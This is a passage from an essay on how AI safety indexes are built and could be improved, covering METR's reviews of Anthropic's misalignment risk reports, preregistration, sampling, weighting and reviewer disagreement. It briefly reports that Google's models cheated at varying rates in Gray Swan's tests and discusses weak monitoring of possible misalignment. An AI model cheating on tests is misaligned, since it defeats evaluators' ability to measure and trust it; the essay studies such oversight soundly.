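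A company may even write a weaker document for the regulator than for itself. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of doing this with its "frontier compliance framework", which he said contains nothing binding about using models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Calvin is right, a rater who scored only the legal document would be scoring the least the company was willing to promise.

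The record may not last either. Mowshowitz also discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law.

The Future of Life Institute already lists the relevant parts of the EU code and of the California, New York and Illinois laws beside its indicators. But it gives them to reviewers only as background and doesn't base grading thresholds on them, so a company that complies with them isn't assured of any particular grade.

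### Reviews from inside a company

Outsiders learn most when a company shows them what it doesn't publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, which is hard to do with a letter grade.

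METR examined the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

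The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring is one of the institute's Existential Safety indicators, and a panel that sees only public evidence and survey answers could easily grade it too generously.

But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. According to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, the company announced a stronger arrangement on October 15. It gives six METR staff nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

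With more access, METR contradicted part of Anthropic's August report, which had also covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report, from February. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

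Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and withholding it may even be good for safety. But Cotra warns that when evaluators publish only an overall judgment, nobody can tell whether they investigated well.

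METR's findings fit the institute's grades for Anthropic reasonably well. METR found serious testing and serious gaps, as one would expect of a company with a C+ for Risk Assessment. But a review of one company can't show whether it should rank above or below another. Such a review can also make the more open company look worse, because METR's criticisms of Anthropic are public and nobody has had the same chance to criticize Mistral.

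METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is its most useful exercise for comparing companies. This pilot assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and it covered all four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over the same month. These are also the top four companies in the institute's ranking, so even this exercise can't show whether the five below them are more dangerous or only more secretive.

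## Would fixing the criteria in advance help?

No outside record can confirm a company's grade, so readers have to rely on how the rater chose the criteria. A rater who writes the criteria after reading the evidence can unintentionally pick ones that produce the ranking everybody expected. Medical researchers guard against a similar problem with *preregistration*, publishing their study plan before they collect the evidence.

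For an AI safety index, the plan would list the indicators, the reason for each, and what a company must do to earn each grade. It would also specify the weights, how the rater treats unanswered questions, and how companies are chosen. The rater would promise to publicly log any later change, with a date and a reason.

### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the results can pick whichever one the drug seems to have improved. A 1997 US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers have to name their main outcome.

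*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares trials from before and after registration became the norm. It covers 55 large randomized trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, even the unsuccessful ones.

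| Trials | Benefit on main outcome | No significant effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 published before 2000, none registered before publication | 17 | 12 | 1 |
| 25 published from 2000 on, all registered before publication | 2 | 22 | 1 |

The success rate fell from 57 to 8 percent. But 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials might have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate.

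The comparison suggests that registering trials in advance caused the drop, but it doesn't prove it. None of the earlier trials was registered in advance and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a move away from comparing drugs with placebos, but they say their study can't establish the cause.

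They also checked only that researchers had registered each trial before publishing its results, not before starting it. They list 18 of the 25 registered trials as starting before 2000, so some researchers may have declared their main outcome when the trial was well under way.

Registration also does little good if nobody compares the plan with the published result. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 trials from leading journals. Researchers had properly registered only 147, and in 46 of those the published main outcome didn't match the registered one. Of the 23 mismatches whose effect Mathieu and colleagues could judge, 19 favored a statistically significant result.

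The problem persisted ten years later. *COMPare* (2019), by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, checked 67 trials as five leading medical journals published them. It found discrepancies that warranted a correction letter in 58 trials, but the journals printed only 23 of the letters. A safety index would be easier to police, since a reader would have only one plan and one report to compare.

### Drafting one indicator in advance

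One indicator in the AI Safety Index covers whether outsiders test a company's model before release. The Future of Life Institute lists what it looks for, including who the testers are, how much access they get and whether they can publish. But it defines the grades only for the whole Risk Assessment domain, not for this indicator. A B means "good validity and elicitation" and a C means "uneven validity or elicitation", where elicitation is drawing out everything a model can do. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which applies.

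A preregistered version might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Draft |
|---|---|
| Question | Did outside organizations test the company's most capable public model before its release? |
| Reason | A company has an incentive to overlook or play down dangers in its own product. |
| Weight | One sixth of the Risk Assessment grade |
| D | The company names at least one outside organization that tested the model before release. |
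| C | As for D, and the tests covered at least two of three dangers (chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control), and at least one tester had a version without the usual safeguards. |
| B | As for C, and at least one tester had two weeks of continuous access, at least one took no payment, and testers can publish their own findings, even if the company reviews them first. |
| A | As for B, and the tests finished before broad use inside the company, and testers can publish without its approval. |
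| F | The company doesn't meet the standard for a D. |
| Payment | Free use of the model for testing doesn't count. |
| Unanswered questions | A condition the company doesn't disclose counts as unmet. |
| Changes | A new standard counts only from the next edition. |

The plan would also have to set a date for deciding which model is the company's most capable. In its Summer 2026 index, the institute judged xAI's risk testing from the company's documents on Grok 4.1 but took benchmark scores from Grok 4.3. It mixed model versions in the same way for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

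The next table applies the draft to the institute's evidence. The last column shows the results if the rater ignored undisclosed conditions for any company that had at least named a tester.

| Company | Silence counts as failing | Silence ignored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | B | B |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C | A |
| Anthropic | D | B |
| The other five | F | F |

Anthropic gets a D in the middle column because the institute's sheet doesn't record whether the UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of the model without safeguards. The AI Security Institute may well have tested one, and a company that knew the standard in advance could say so. Meta would get an A in the last column mainly because it didn't disclose whom it paid or what its testers could publish. OpenAI disclosed more but can't get an A, because it reported that its outside testing finished only after broad internal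 use and that testers need its approval to publish pre-release results.

So a rater who chose the rule on silence after reading the evidence could raise Anthropic by two grades or put Meta in first place. The standards used here were also chosen after seeing the evidence, so the resulting grades only illustrate the method and can't fairly replace the institute's grades.

Definite standards also make mistakes easier to catch. In its summary, the institute says OpenAI is the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, but the grading sheet also has an entry for Meta, which says Meta's tests finished before broad internal use. A reviewer who had to check that condition for every company would probably have noticed the discrepancy.

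### What raters publish before they grade

Stanford's transparency index comes closest to preregistration. Wan and colleagues designed the 2025 indicators between January and March of that year, had outsiders review them, and only then contacted companies. Participating companies saw all 100 indicators and had four weeks to report, with extensions of up to two weeks. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 decisions, so the standards seem to leave fairly little to personal judgment.

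The choice of companies was less settled. Stanford contacted 23 and scored the seven that submitted reports. It also scored six that hadn't, including Anthropic and xAI, because of their importance. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and got no score. If the rule were fixed in advance, a company would know whether declining could spare it a bad result.

According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, published a general plan for managing AI risk and then adapted it into rating criteria. Detailed weights were public by July 2025, when a grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced some of them. For instance, covering the known risks in the research literature was worth 5 percent of a company's score. It counted for half of a category that made up 40 percent of Risk Identification, which was a quarter of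 the total.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. A company that disputes a score can therefore argue about a particular sentence in its framework.

The Future of Life Institute gives companies a good idea of what to expect, but it doesn't commit to fixed criteria. Nearly all the indicators in its Summer 2026 index had appeared in the previous edition. The survey had the same four sections as the one in the institute's December 2025 report, with the same number of questions in each. But the institute had changed several indicators between the two editions before that, so companies couldn't count on the list staying the same.

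The Future of Life Institute's two new indicators, on military work and major incidents, most needed advance notice. Both cover events that were already in the news, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, and the institute doesn't mention announcing them before grading in its account of its method. It could easily have done so by publishing blank grading sheets, with the grading scales, when it emailed its survey about six weeks before grading began.

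Reviewers could also commit to weights before seeing the evidence. At present, the sheets only have space for an optional comment where reviewers can explain their choices. The institute could ask each reviewer to divide 100 points among a domain's indicators. Reviewers would keep their independence but would find it harder to adjust the weights to suit a favorite company. They would need some way to depart from the weights when a company did something extraordinary, and should explain any departure.

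Scorecard groups such as Heritage Action announce some votes beforehand, but they can't publish a full list in January because nobody knows which bills will reach the floor. They could instead publish a rule for choosing votes. If the American Conservative Union had said at the start of 2017 that it would score every Senate roll call on a Supreme Court nominee, it would have counted all four votes on Neil Gorsuch instead of only the party-line one. An AI index can publish most of its questions in advance, because they come up every year.

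### Biased criteria can still come first

Preregistration stops a rater from adding an indicator after learning who would fail it, or from dropping one that embarrasses a company the rater likes, but it doesn't make the indicators fair. If the Future of Life Institute announced a year ahead that it would score companies on whether they endorsed its superintelligence statement, it would still be scoring them on support for its own cause. Critics would at least have time to object before the grades came out.

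Fixing the criteria in advance also gives weaker protection here than in medicine. When researchers register a drug trial before it starts, the results don't exist yet, but a rater who writes an indicator on whistleblowing policies already knows that Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs. SaferAI wrote its criteria after OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published frameworks. Wan and colleagues had two years of results when they rewrote Stanford's indicators, keeping only nine of the 100 unchanged. They had good reasons for the changes, but they could hardly avoid knowing which companies tended to disclose what.

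Advance criteria are therefore most useful for facts that don't exist yet, such as how outsiders will test a company's next model or whether the company will report its next serious incident on time. For policies that are already public, a rater can win more trust by adopting criteria that somebody else wrote. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) was written for others to use. According to Stelling and colleagues, it sets out seven criteria with grades from A to F but doesn't apply them to any company. A rater who used it couldn't have tailored the criteria to produce a preferred ranking.

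Borrowed criteria aren't necessarily better, though. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that its six quality levels may be hard to tell apart, and that it weights all its criteria equally although they are unlikely to be equally important.

### Advance notice tells companies what to game

A company that knows the criteria can aim for a high score, and SaferAI's results suggest how much it could gain. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practice of any rival on every criterion would score 51 percent. The median company scored 18 percent, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34 percent. They rightly offer the 51 percent figure as evidence that companies could do better right away. But because SaferAI rates documents, a company could also get most of the way to 51 percent by copying its rivals' best paragraphs without following them.

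Keeping the criteria secret would be a poor answer, because raters want companies to improve, and a company can't work toward a standard it has never seen. Until the grade was public, the company also couldn't point out that a question was ambiguous or didn't apply to it.

Announcing criteria in advance does the least harm when a company can meet them only by actually doing what the rater wants. For example, a company can't easily fake giving two weeks of access to an outside tester who is free to publish. Four weeks' notice gives a company time to describe what it already does or write a new policy, but probably not to arrange serious outside testing. With a year's notice, it could also arrange the testing, so a rater who wants changes in practice should announce demanding standards early.

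A rater could also publish its principles and a large pool of possible indicators, then draw some of the indicators after the deadline for evidence. It might promise to score 30 indicators every time and draw another 15 from a published list of 40. A company that wanted a good grade would have to attend to all 70. The draw must be random, or otherwise outside the rater's control, so that the rater can't pick indicators to suit the result.

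Drawing the indicators from a larger pool works best when they are numerous and similar, like the questions in a safety test. It works badly for one-off questions that every reader would want answered, such as whether a company has a safety framework at all. It also doesn't help much if all the indicators are about paperwork, because a company's lawyers could write 70 policies instead of 45. Using a different draw each year would also make grades harder to compare over time.

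A rater can commit to a plan for tests that have to stay private without revealing it. It runs a file of the full plan through a standard program that turns it into a short code, called a cryptographic hash, and publishes only the code. Changing even one word of the plan would change the code, so when the rater later releases the plan, anyone can run the same program and confirm that it is the original. Gray Swan, which keeps its test questions private, could use this method to show that it hadn't swapped any after seeing how the models did. To let others check, it would eventually have to release the old questions and stop using them.

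A list of indicators fixed in advance will miss some later developments. One fixed in December 2025 with no room for additions would have missed the controversy over military AI that grew in the first half of 2026, and readers would reasonably have wondered why. A rater could instead report a new indicator separately in the first edition that includes it, and count it toward the grade only from the next edition. If the Future of Life Institute had done this in 2026, readers would know whether Meta's lower grade for Current Harms came from the new indicator on incidents or from the existing ones.

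## What else can the designers of an index change?

Even if a rater commits to its criteria in advance, the criteria may be biased, managers may interfere with finished grades, reviewers may disagree, and readers may misunderstand the result. Designers can address each of these problems, though every remedy has a drawback.

### Picking items at random

A rater who draws votes at random can't favor anyone, even unconsciously. But a small random sample might not represent the whole record well, so Kisaalita tested how small it could be. For twenty Congresses, starting in 1979, she excluded votes on which nearly everyone agreed and drew 100 random samples from the rest. She used a version of NOMINATE to estimate legislators' positions from each sample, then compared them with positions from the full record.

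The average correlation with the full record was 0.98 for samples of 100 votes and 0.89 for samples of 20. In a further test on the first eleven Congresses, the correlation was 0.92 for samples of 25 votes, about as many as a typical scorecard uses.

In her first attempt, the 20-vote samples had an average correlation of only 0.05, because she had let the software place legislators who had voted on as few as five of the sampled votes. The match suddenly became close when she raised the minimum from 10 votes to 11. Such an abrupt jump is probably a quirk of the software, but it shows that a fair sample can still produce nonsense if nobody checks the calculation.

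Raw percentages from a random sample are also noisy. A member who sides with a group on 60 percent of all votes would usually score between 40 and 80 percent on 25 randomly chosen votes. With 100 votes, the range narrows to 50 to 70 percent.

The teachers' union's hand-picked votes matched the full record more closely than the random samples of 20 or 25 votes did, but less closely than the random samples of 100. For a scorecard of ordinary length, the main advantage of choosing votes at random is therefore trust, since a senator with a low score can't complain that the group went looking for embarrassing votes.

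A random draw requires a complete list, and no one has a list of everything an AI company does. If a rater drew from a pool of indicators it wrote itself, the pool would still reflect its biases. Random sampling is more useful for choosing evidence. A tester could list every model a company sells and test a few at random. This would have been informative in Google's case, because its models cheated at such different rates in Gray Swan's tests. An auditor with access to a company could read a random sample of its agents' transcripts.

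### Mixing easy and hard items

Random sampling doesn't guarantee a good spread of cutpoints. A rater can instead choose items of varied difficulty, as Kisaalita did for the 20-vote benchmark she used to test for artificial extremism. She calculated how much information each set of votes gave about legislators at five points on the left-right line. Quadrupling the information halves the margin of error.

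| Legislator's position | Benchmark | American Conservative Union | Americans for Democratic Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme liberal | 6.6 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Liberal | 18.6 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| Moderate | 26.6 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Conservative | 19.1 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| Extreme conservative | 6.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

For moderates, the benchmark gave about 50% more information than the Conservative Union's votes, which would cut the margin of error by nearly a fifth. A real rater couldn't do quite so well, because Kisaalita picked the benchmark's votes after seeing how everyone had voted.

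The AI Safety Index could include more easy items in its hardest domain. Six of the nine companies got an F for Existential Safety, so the grades don't distinguish between them. Yet the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers were pleased to see Meta begin to engage with the most serious risks, while it says Mistral's leaders consistently downplay them. A few modest indicators, such as whether a company has published any research on controlling advanced AI, would show that difference. The drawback is that companies would earn points for doing very little, and some would advertise those points.

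### How managers changed a ranking at the World Bank

Even when an index's items are well chosen, the rater's own managers can change the results. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there, and governments cared a lot about their rank. The Bank later hired a law firm to find out why some of the data looked wrong, and *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened.

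In October 2017 the finished draft of the next edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank's leaders were asking member governments, including China's, for more capital. Aides to the Bank's president had staff recalculate the score with Hong Kong's data added, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons and asked for another solution.

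After a manager had approved the report for printing, a small group of the report's managers looked for data points open to "reasonable question", reopened the tables and changed three data points. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured loans that experts disagreed about. China's score rose by nearly one point, and its rank went back to 78th.

Two years later, Jordan ranked as the most improved country in the draft of another edition. A director told staff to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. They checked Jordan's data, found it correct, and raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. The Bank also sold advice to the Saudi government. After an earlier disappointing result, its staff had worked to bring *Doing Business* into those contracts.

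Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" of the investigation, according to Taiwan News. The World Bank (2021) discontinued the report the day after the investigators submitted their findings.

The managers looked for judgment calls that could reasonably have gone either way and decided three of them in China's favor, so nobody had to invent a number. Most of the AI Safety Index consists of judgment calls, so a similar change there would be very hard to detect. An AI rater that sold testing or advice to the companies it graded would face the same temptation as the Bank.

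### Separating the people who choose, grade and campaign

The obvious precaution is to keep anyone who raises money, sells services or campaigns out of the grading. The Future of Life Institute partly does this by leaving the grading to outside experts, and there is no sign that anyone has altered the experts' grades. But the institute, which lobbies for AI laws, still chooses the indicators and gathers the evidence.

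The institute could have a second outside panel choose the indicators without grading any companies. Such a panel might well have dropped the indicator on the institute's own superintelligence statement. This would require more volunteers, and people who never handle the evidence might ask for facts that no company discloses, so the staff would have to advise them on what information is available.

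### Corrections from companies

Companies can spot factual mistakes that a rater has missed. Stanford let companies respond to its draft scores, and the companies clarified or corrected many of their disclosures. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey, but its account of its method doesn't mention letting them check the finished grading sheets. The sheets went to reviewers on June 3, the same day the institute stopped collecting evidence, so companies had no time to check them first. A two-week gap would give them that time with little extra work for the institute.

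China's complaints to the World Bank show how this could go wrong. Machen and colleagues don't accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, and countries often raised concerns about their rank. The problem was that they raised them privately with people who could change the result. An AI rater could accept only written corrections of fact, submitted before a fixed date, and publish them with its replies. This would still favor companies with large policy teams, which have the staff to contest every line.

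### Independent audits

The changes to China's data stayed hidden for more than two years. According to the World Bank, its management paused the report and ordered reviews and audits after someone reported irregularities internally in June 2020. The law firm alone collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen people.

No small nonprofit could pay for that every six months, but a much smaller audit would still be useful. An outsider could receive the reviewers' confidential grades, recalculate the averages, check a random tenth of the facts on the grading sheets and publish the error rate.

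The Summer 2026 report contains slips that such a check might catch. It refers in one place to "eight companies" and then lists nine. Its method chapter describes the Governance domain as covering how openly companies share information and how their public messaging aligns with good governance, which sounds like the Information Sharing domain. The first slip is harmless, but the second could matter if a reviewer took it as guidance. An audit like this would catch mistakes and altered grades but not a bias in the choice of indicators.

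### Publishing how far reviewers disagree

A company averages 2.0 if four reviewers all give it a C, or if two give it an A and two give it an F. Readers of the AI Safety Index can't distinguish these cases, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grading consistent, but it doesn't show how inconsistent the grading is.

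Disagreement among reviewers could be large enough to affect how companies rank. Suppose reviewers' grades for the same company and domain have a standard deviation of one full letter grade. If all seven reviewers graded the domain, its average would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If the errors in the six domains were unrelated, the overall score would have a margin of about 0.3, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. With fewer reviewers, the margin would be wider. But a reviewer who is harsh on everyone lowers every company's score, so the gaps between companies may be more reliable than the scores.

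The institute could publish the number of graders, the lowest grade and the highest grade for each company in each domain. It should also report how far apart two reviewers' grades typically are. The usual statistic for agreement, the intraclass correlation, would overstate agreement on this index because it compares differences between companies with differences between reviewers. Reviewers who agreed that Anthropic was far ahead of Mistral would produce a high figure even if they disagreed about Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

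Confidentiality is useful because an academic may be reluctant to publicly fail a company that funds colleagues or hires students. Replacing reviewers' names with numbers would do little to protect them, since the institute names all seven and some have distinctive views. Publishing the range of grades would reveal less.

### Recalculating the ranking

Even if reviewers agreed on everything, the ranking would still depend on how the institute combines their grades. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the standard check. A rater recalculates the results after leaving out items, changing the weights, filling gaps in the data differently, or combining the parts by another formula. *Uncertainty analysis* measures how far the results could move, and *sensitivity analysis* shows which choices move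 them most. The rater then publishes each country's rank with upper and lower bounds.

The AI Safety Index report includes no such analysis, but anyone can do part of one by leaving out one domain at a time. Leaving out Existential Safety or Information Sharing barely changes the ranking. The table shows the results of leaving out each of the other four domains.

As before, the results are ranges. xAI's overall score of 0.65 means that its six domain scores add up to about 3.90. Its F for Current Harms could be any score from 0 to 0.7, again assuming that the institute rounds down. The other five domains therefore average between 0.64 and 0.78, or between 0.63 and 0.79 after allowing for rounding in the overall score.

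| Company | Without Risk Assessment | Without Current Harms | Without Safety Frameworks | Without Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.65–2.74 | 2.59–2.66 | 2.59–2.66 | 2.53–2.60 |
| OpenAI | 2.19–2.28 | 2.27–2.34 | 2.19–2.28 | 2.27–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.87–1.96 | 1.95–2.02 | 1.95–2.02 | 2.01–2.08 |
| Meta | 1.24–1.33 | 1.38–1.45 | 1.18–1.25 | 1.24–1.33 |
| Z.ai | 0.91–1.06 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.91–1.06 |
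| Alibaba Cloud | 0.90–1.05 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.84–0.91 |
| xAI | 0.57–0.65 | 0.63–0.79 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.63–0.79 |
| DeepSeek | 0.42–0.57 | 0.36–0.43 | 0.42–0.57 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Mistral | 0.25–0.40 | 0.25–0.40 | 0.25–0.40 | 0.25–0.40 |

The top four companies stay in the same order whichever domain is left out, but the order below them is much less certain. Without Current Harms, the ranges for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI overlap, so xAI could be fifth, sixth or seventh. DeepSeek and Mistral might also swap places in that case. Without Safety Frameworks, DeepSeek might overtake xAI. The institute could settle these questions by publishing domain scores to two decimal places.

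Changing the domain weights has a similar effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a higher grade than every other company in every domain, so no set of weights could push any of them out of the top three. OpenAI leads Anthropic only in Risk Assessment, and that domain would have to count for more than half of the total for OpenAI to come first. Meta could lose fourth place more easily. If the other domains shared the remaining weight equally, Z.ai would overtake Meta at some Current Harms weight between 37 and 49 percent.

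### Equal weights and unequal influence

Giving each domain one sixth of the score doesn't give each the same influence on the ranking. *Ratings and Rankings*, a statistical paper, reports that the designers of an index usually can't give its parts the importance they intend by adjusting the weights alone, because the parts are correlated.

A domain also contributes more to the gap between companies when its grades are more spread out. Grades for Governance ran from F to B, while those for Existential Safety ran only from F to D+. Of the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral, Governance accounts for between 0.38 and 0.55 points, and Existential Safety for at most 0.28.

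Averaging also lets a company offset a bad grade in one domain with a good grade in another. Suppose a company has a B in five domains and a D in the sixth. Raising the D to a C would add 0.17 to its average, and so would raising one of the Bs to an A. The OECD handbook describes an alternative, the geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root. Under that formula, raising the D to a C would add 0.31, while raising a B to an A would add only 0.12.

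A geometric mean would give companies a stronger reason to work on their worst domain, which for the three leaders is Existential Safety. But a zero in any domain would reduce a company's overall score to zero. This would happen to any of the six companies that failed Existential Safety if every reviewer gave it an F. The institute would need to set the lowest grade above zero, and the results would depend heavily on the value it chose.

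### What people make of a rating

A sound calculation can still mislead readers. Broockman and colleagues measured the size of this problem for legislator ratings in experiments with 3,958 Americans in 2018 and another 3,892 in 2020. People first said how they would vote on eight or nine real bills. Most then saw their own representative's party and one real interest group's rating of that representative, and guessed how the representative had voted on the same bills.

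In the first survey, seeing a rating from a relevant group made people 0.3 percentage points less accurate about the vote, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In the second, it made them 1.7 points more accurate, almost entirely because of ratings from the Human Rights Campaign, which works on gay and transgender rights. People who knew a lot about politics did little better.

The ratings changed what people believed. In the first survey, people who saw a high rating thought their representative agreed with them on more bills than people who saw a low rating did, by about a third of a bill on average. In the second, a high rating also raised support for the representative by 0.15 standard deviations, about a seventh of the usual difference between Democrats and Republicans.

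Respondents overwhelmingly understood that a high rating meant the group usually agreed with the representative, but they didn't know what the group wanted.

The word "safety" also lets readers assume that a rater shares their concerns. A parent may think a C+ for safety is about children, and an office manager may think it is about confidential files. The AI Safety Index covers some of both, but each is a small part of the grade. Designers could help by printing the rater's aims beside the grade, or by replacing the single letter with something harder to misread.

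### Ranges, profiles and minimum standards

Designers could publish a range of ranks for each company. When we leave out each of the six domains in turn, the top four companies keep their places, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank between fifth and seventh, xAI between fifth and eighth, DeepSeek between seventh and ninth, and Mistral eighth or ninth. If anything, these ranges are too narrow, because they ignore disagreement between reviewers and mistakes in the evidence. Ranges would make duller headlines, and a rater who wants to put pressure on companies may want to name a single company as last.

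Another option is to drop the overall grade and show only the domain grades. The OECD handbook uses an index of countries' technological achievement to show what an overall score can hide. Finland and Japan had similar overall scores, 74 and 70, but Finland scored 19 for patents and 100 for university education, while Japan scored 100 for patents and 36 for university education. Anthropic's C+ likewise combines grades ranging from a B+ for Information Sharing to a D+ for Existential Safety. The institute already prints the domain grades under the overall one, but journalists will quote the overall grade as long as the institute publishes it.

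A rater can also set minimum standards. FAR.AI published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" alongside its ranking, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains, so customers can check whether a model is good enough as well as whether it beats its rivals. For the AI Safety Index, a minimum might require a published safety framework, a published whistleblowing policy and outside testing before release. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published both documents. They also let outsiders test their models before release, so they would pass and the other seven companies would fail.

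That result is easy to understand and check, but it creates a sharp cutpoint. Google DeepMind would fail along with Mistral, and a company that had passed would have no further reason to improve. A minimum standard therefore works better if the index also keeps the domain grades.

Raters could test which format works best by copying Broockman and colleagues' design. They would show different people the same results as a letter grade, a range or a set of domain grades, then ask factual questions, such as which companies have published a whistleblowing policy. A format isn't worth publishing if its readers are no better informed than people who saw no results, even if it gets many headlines.
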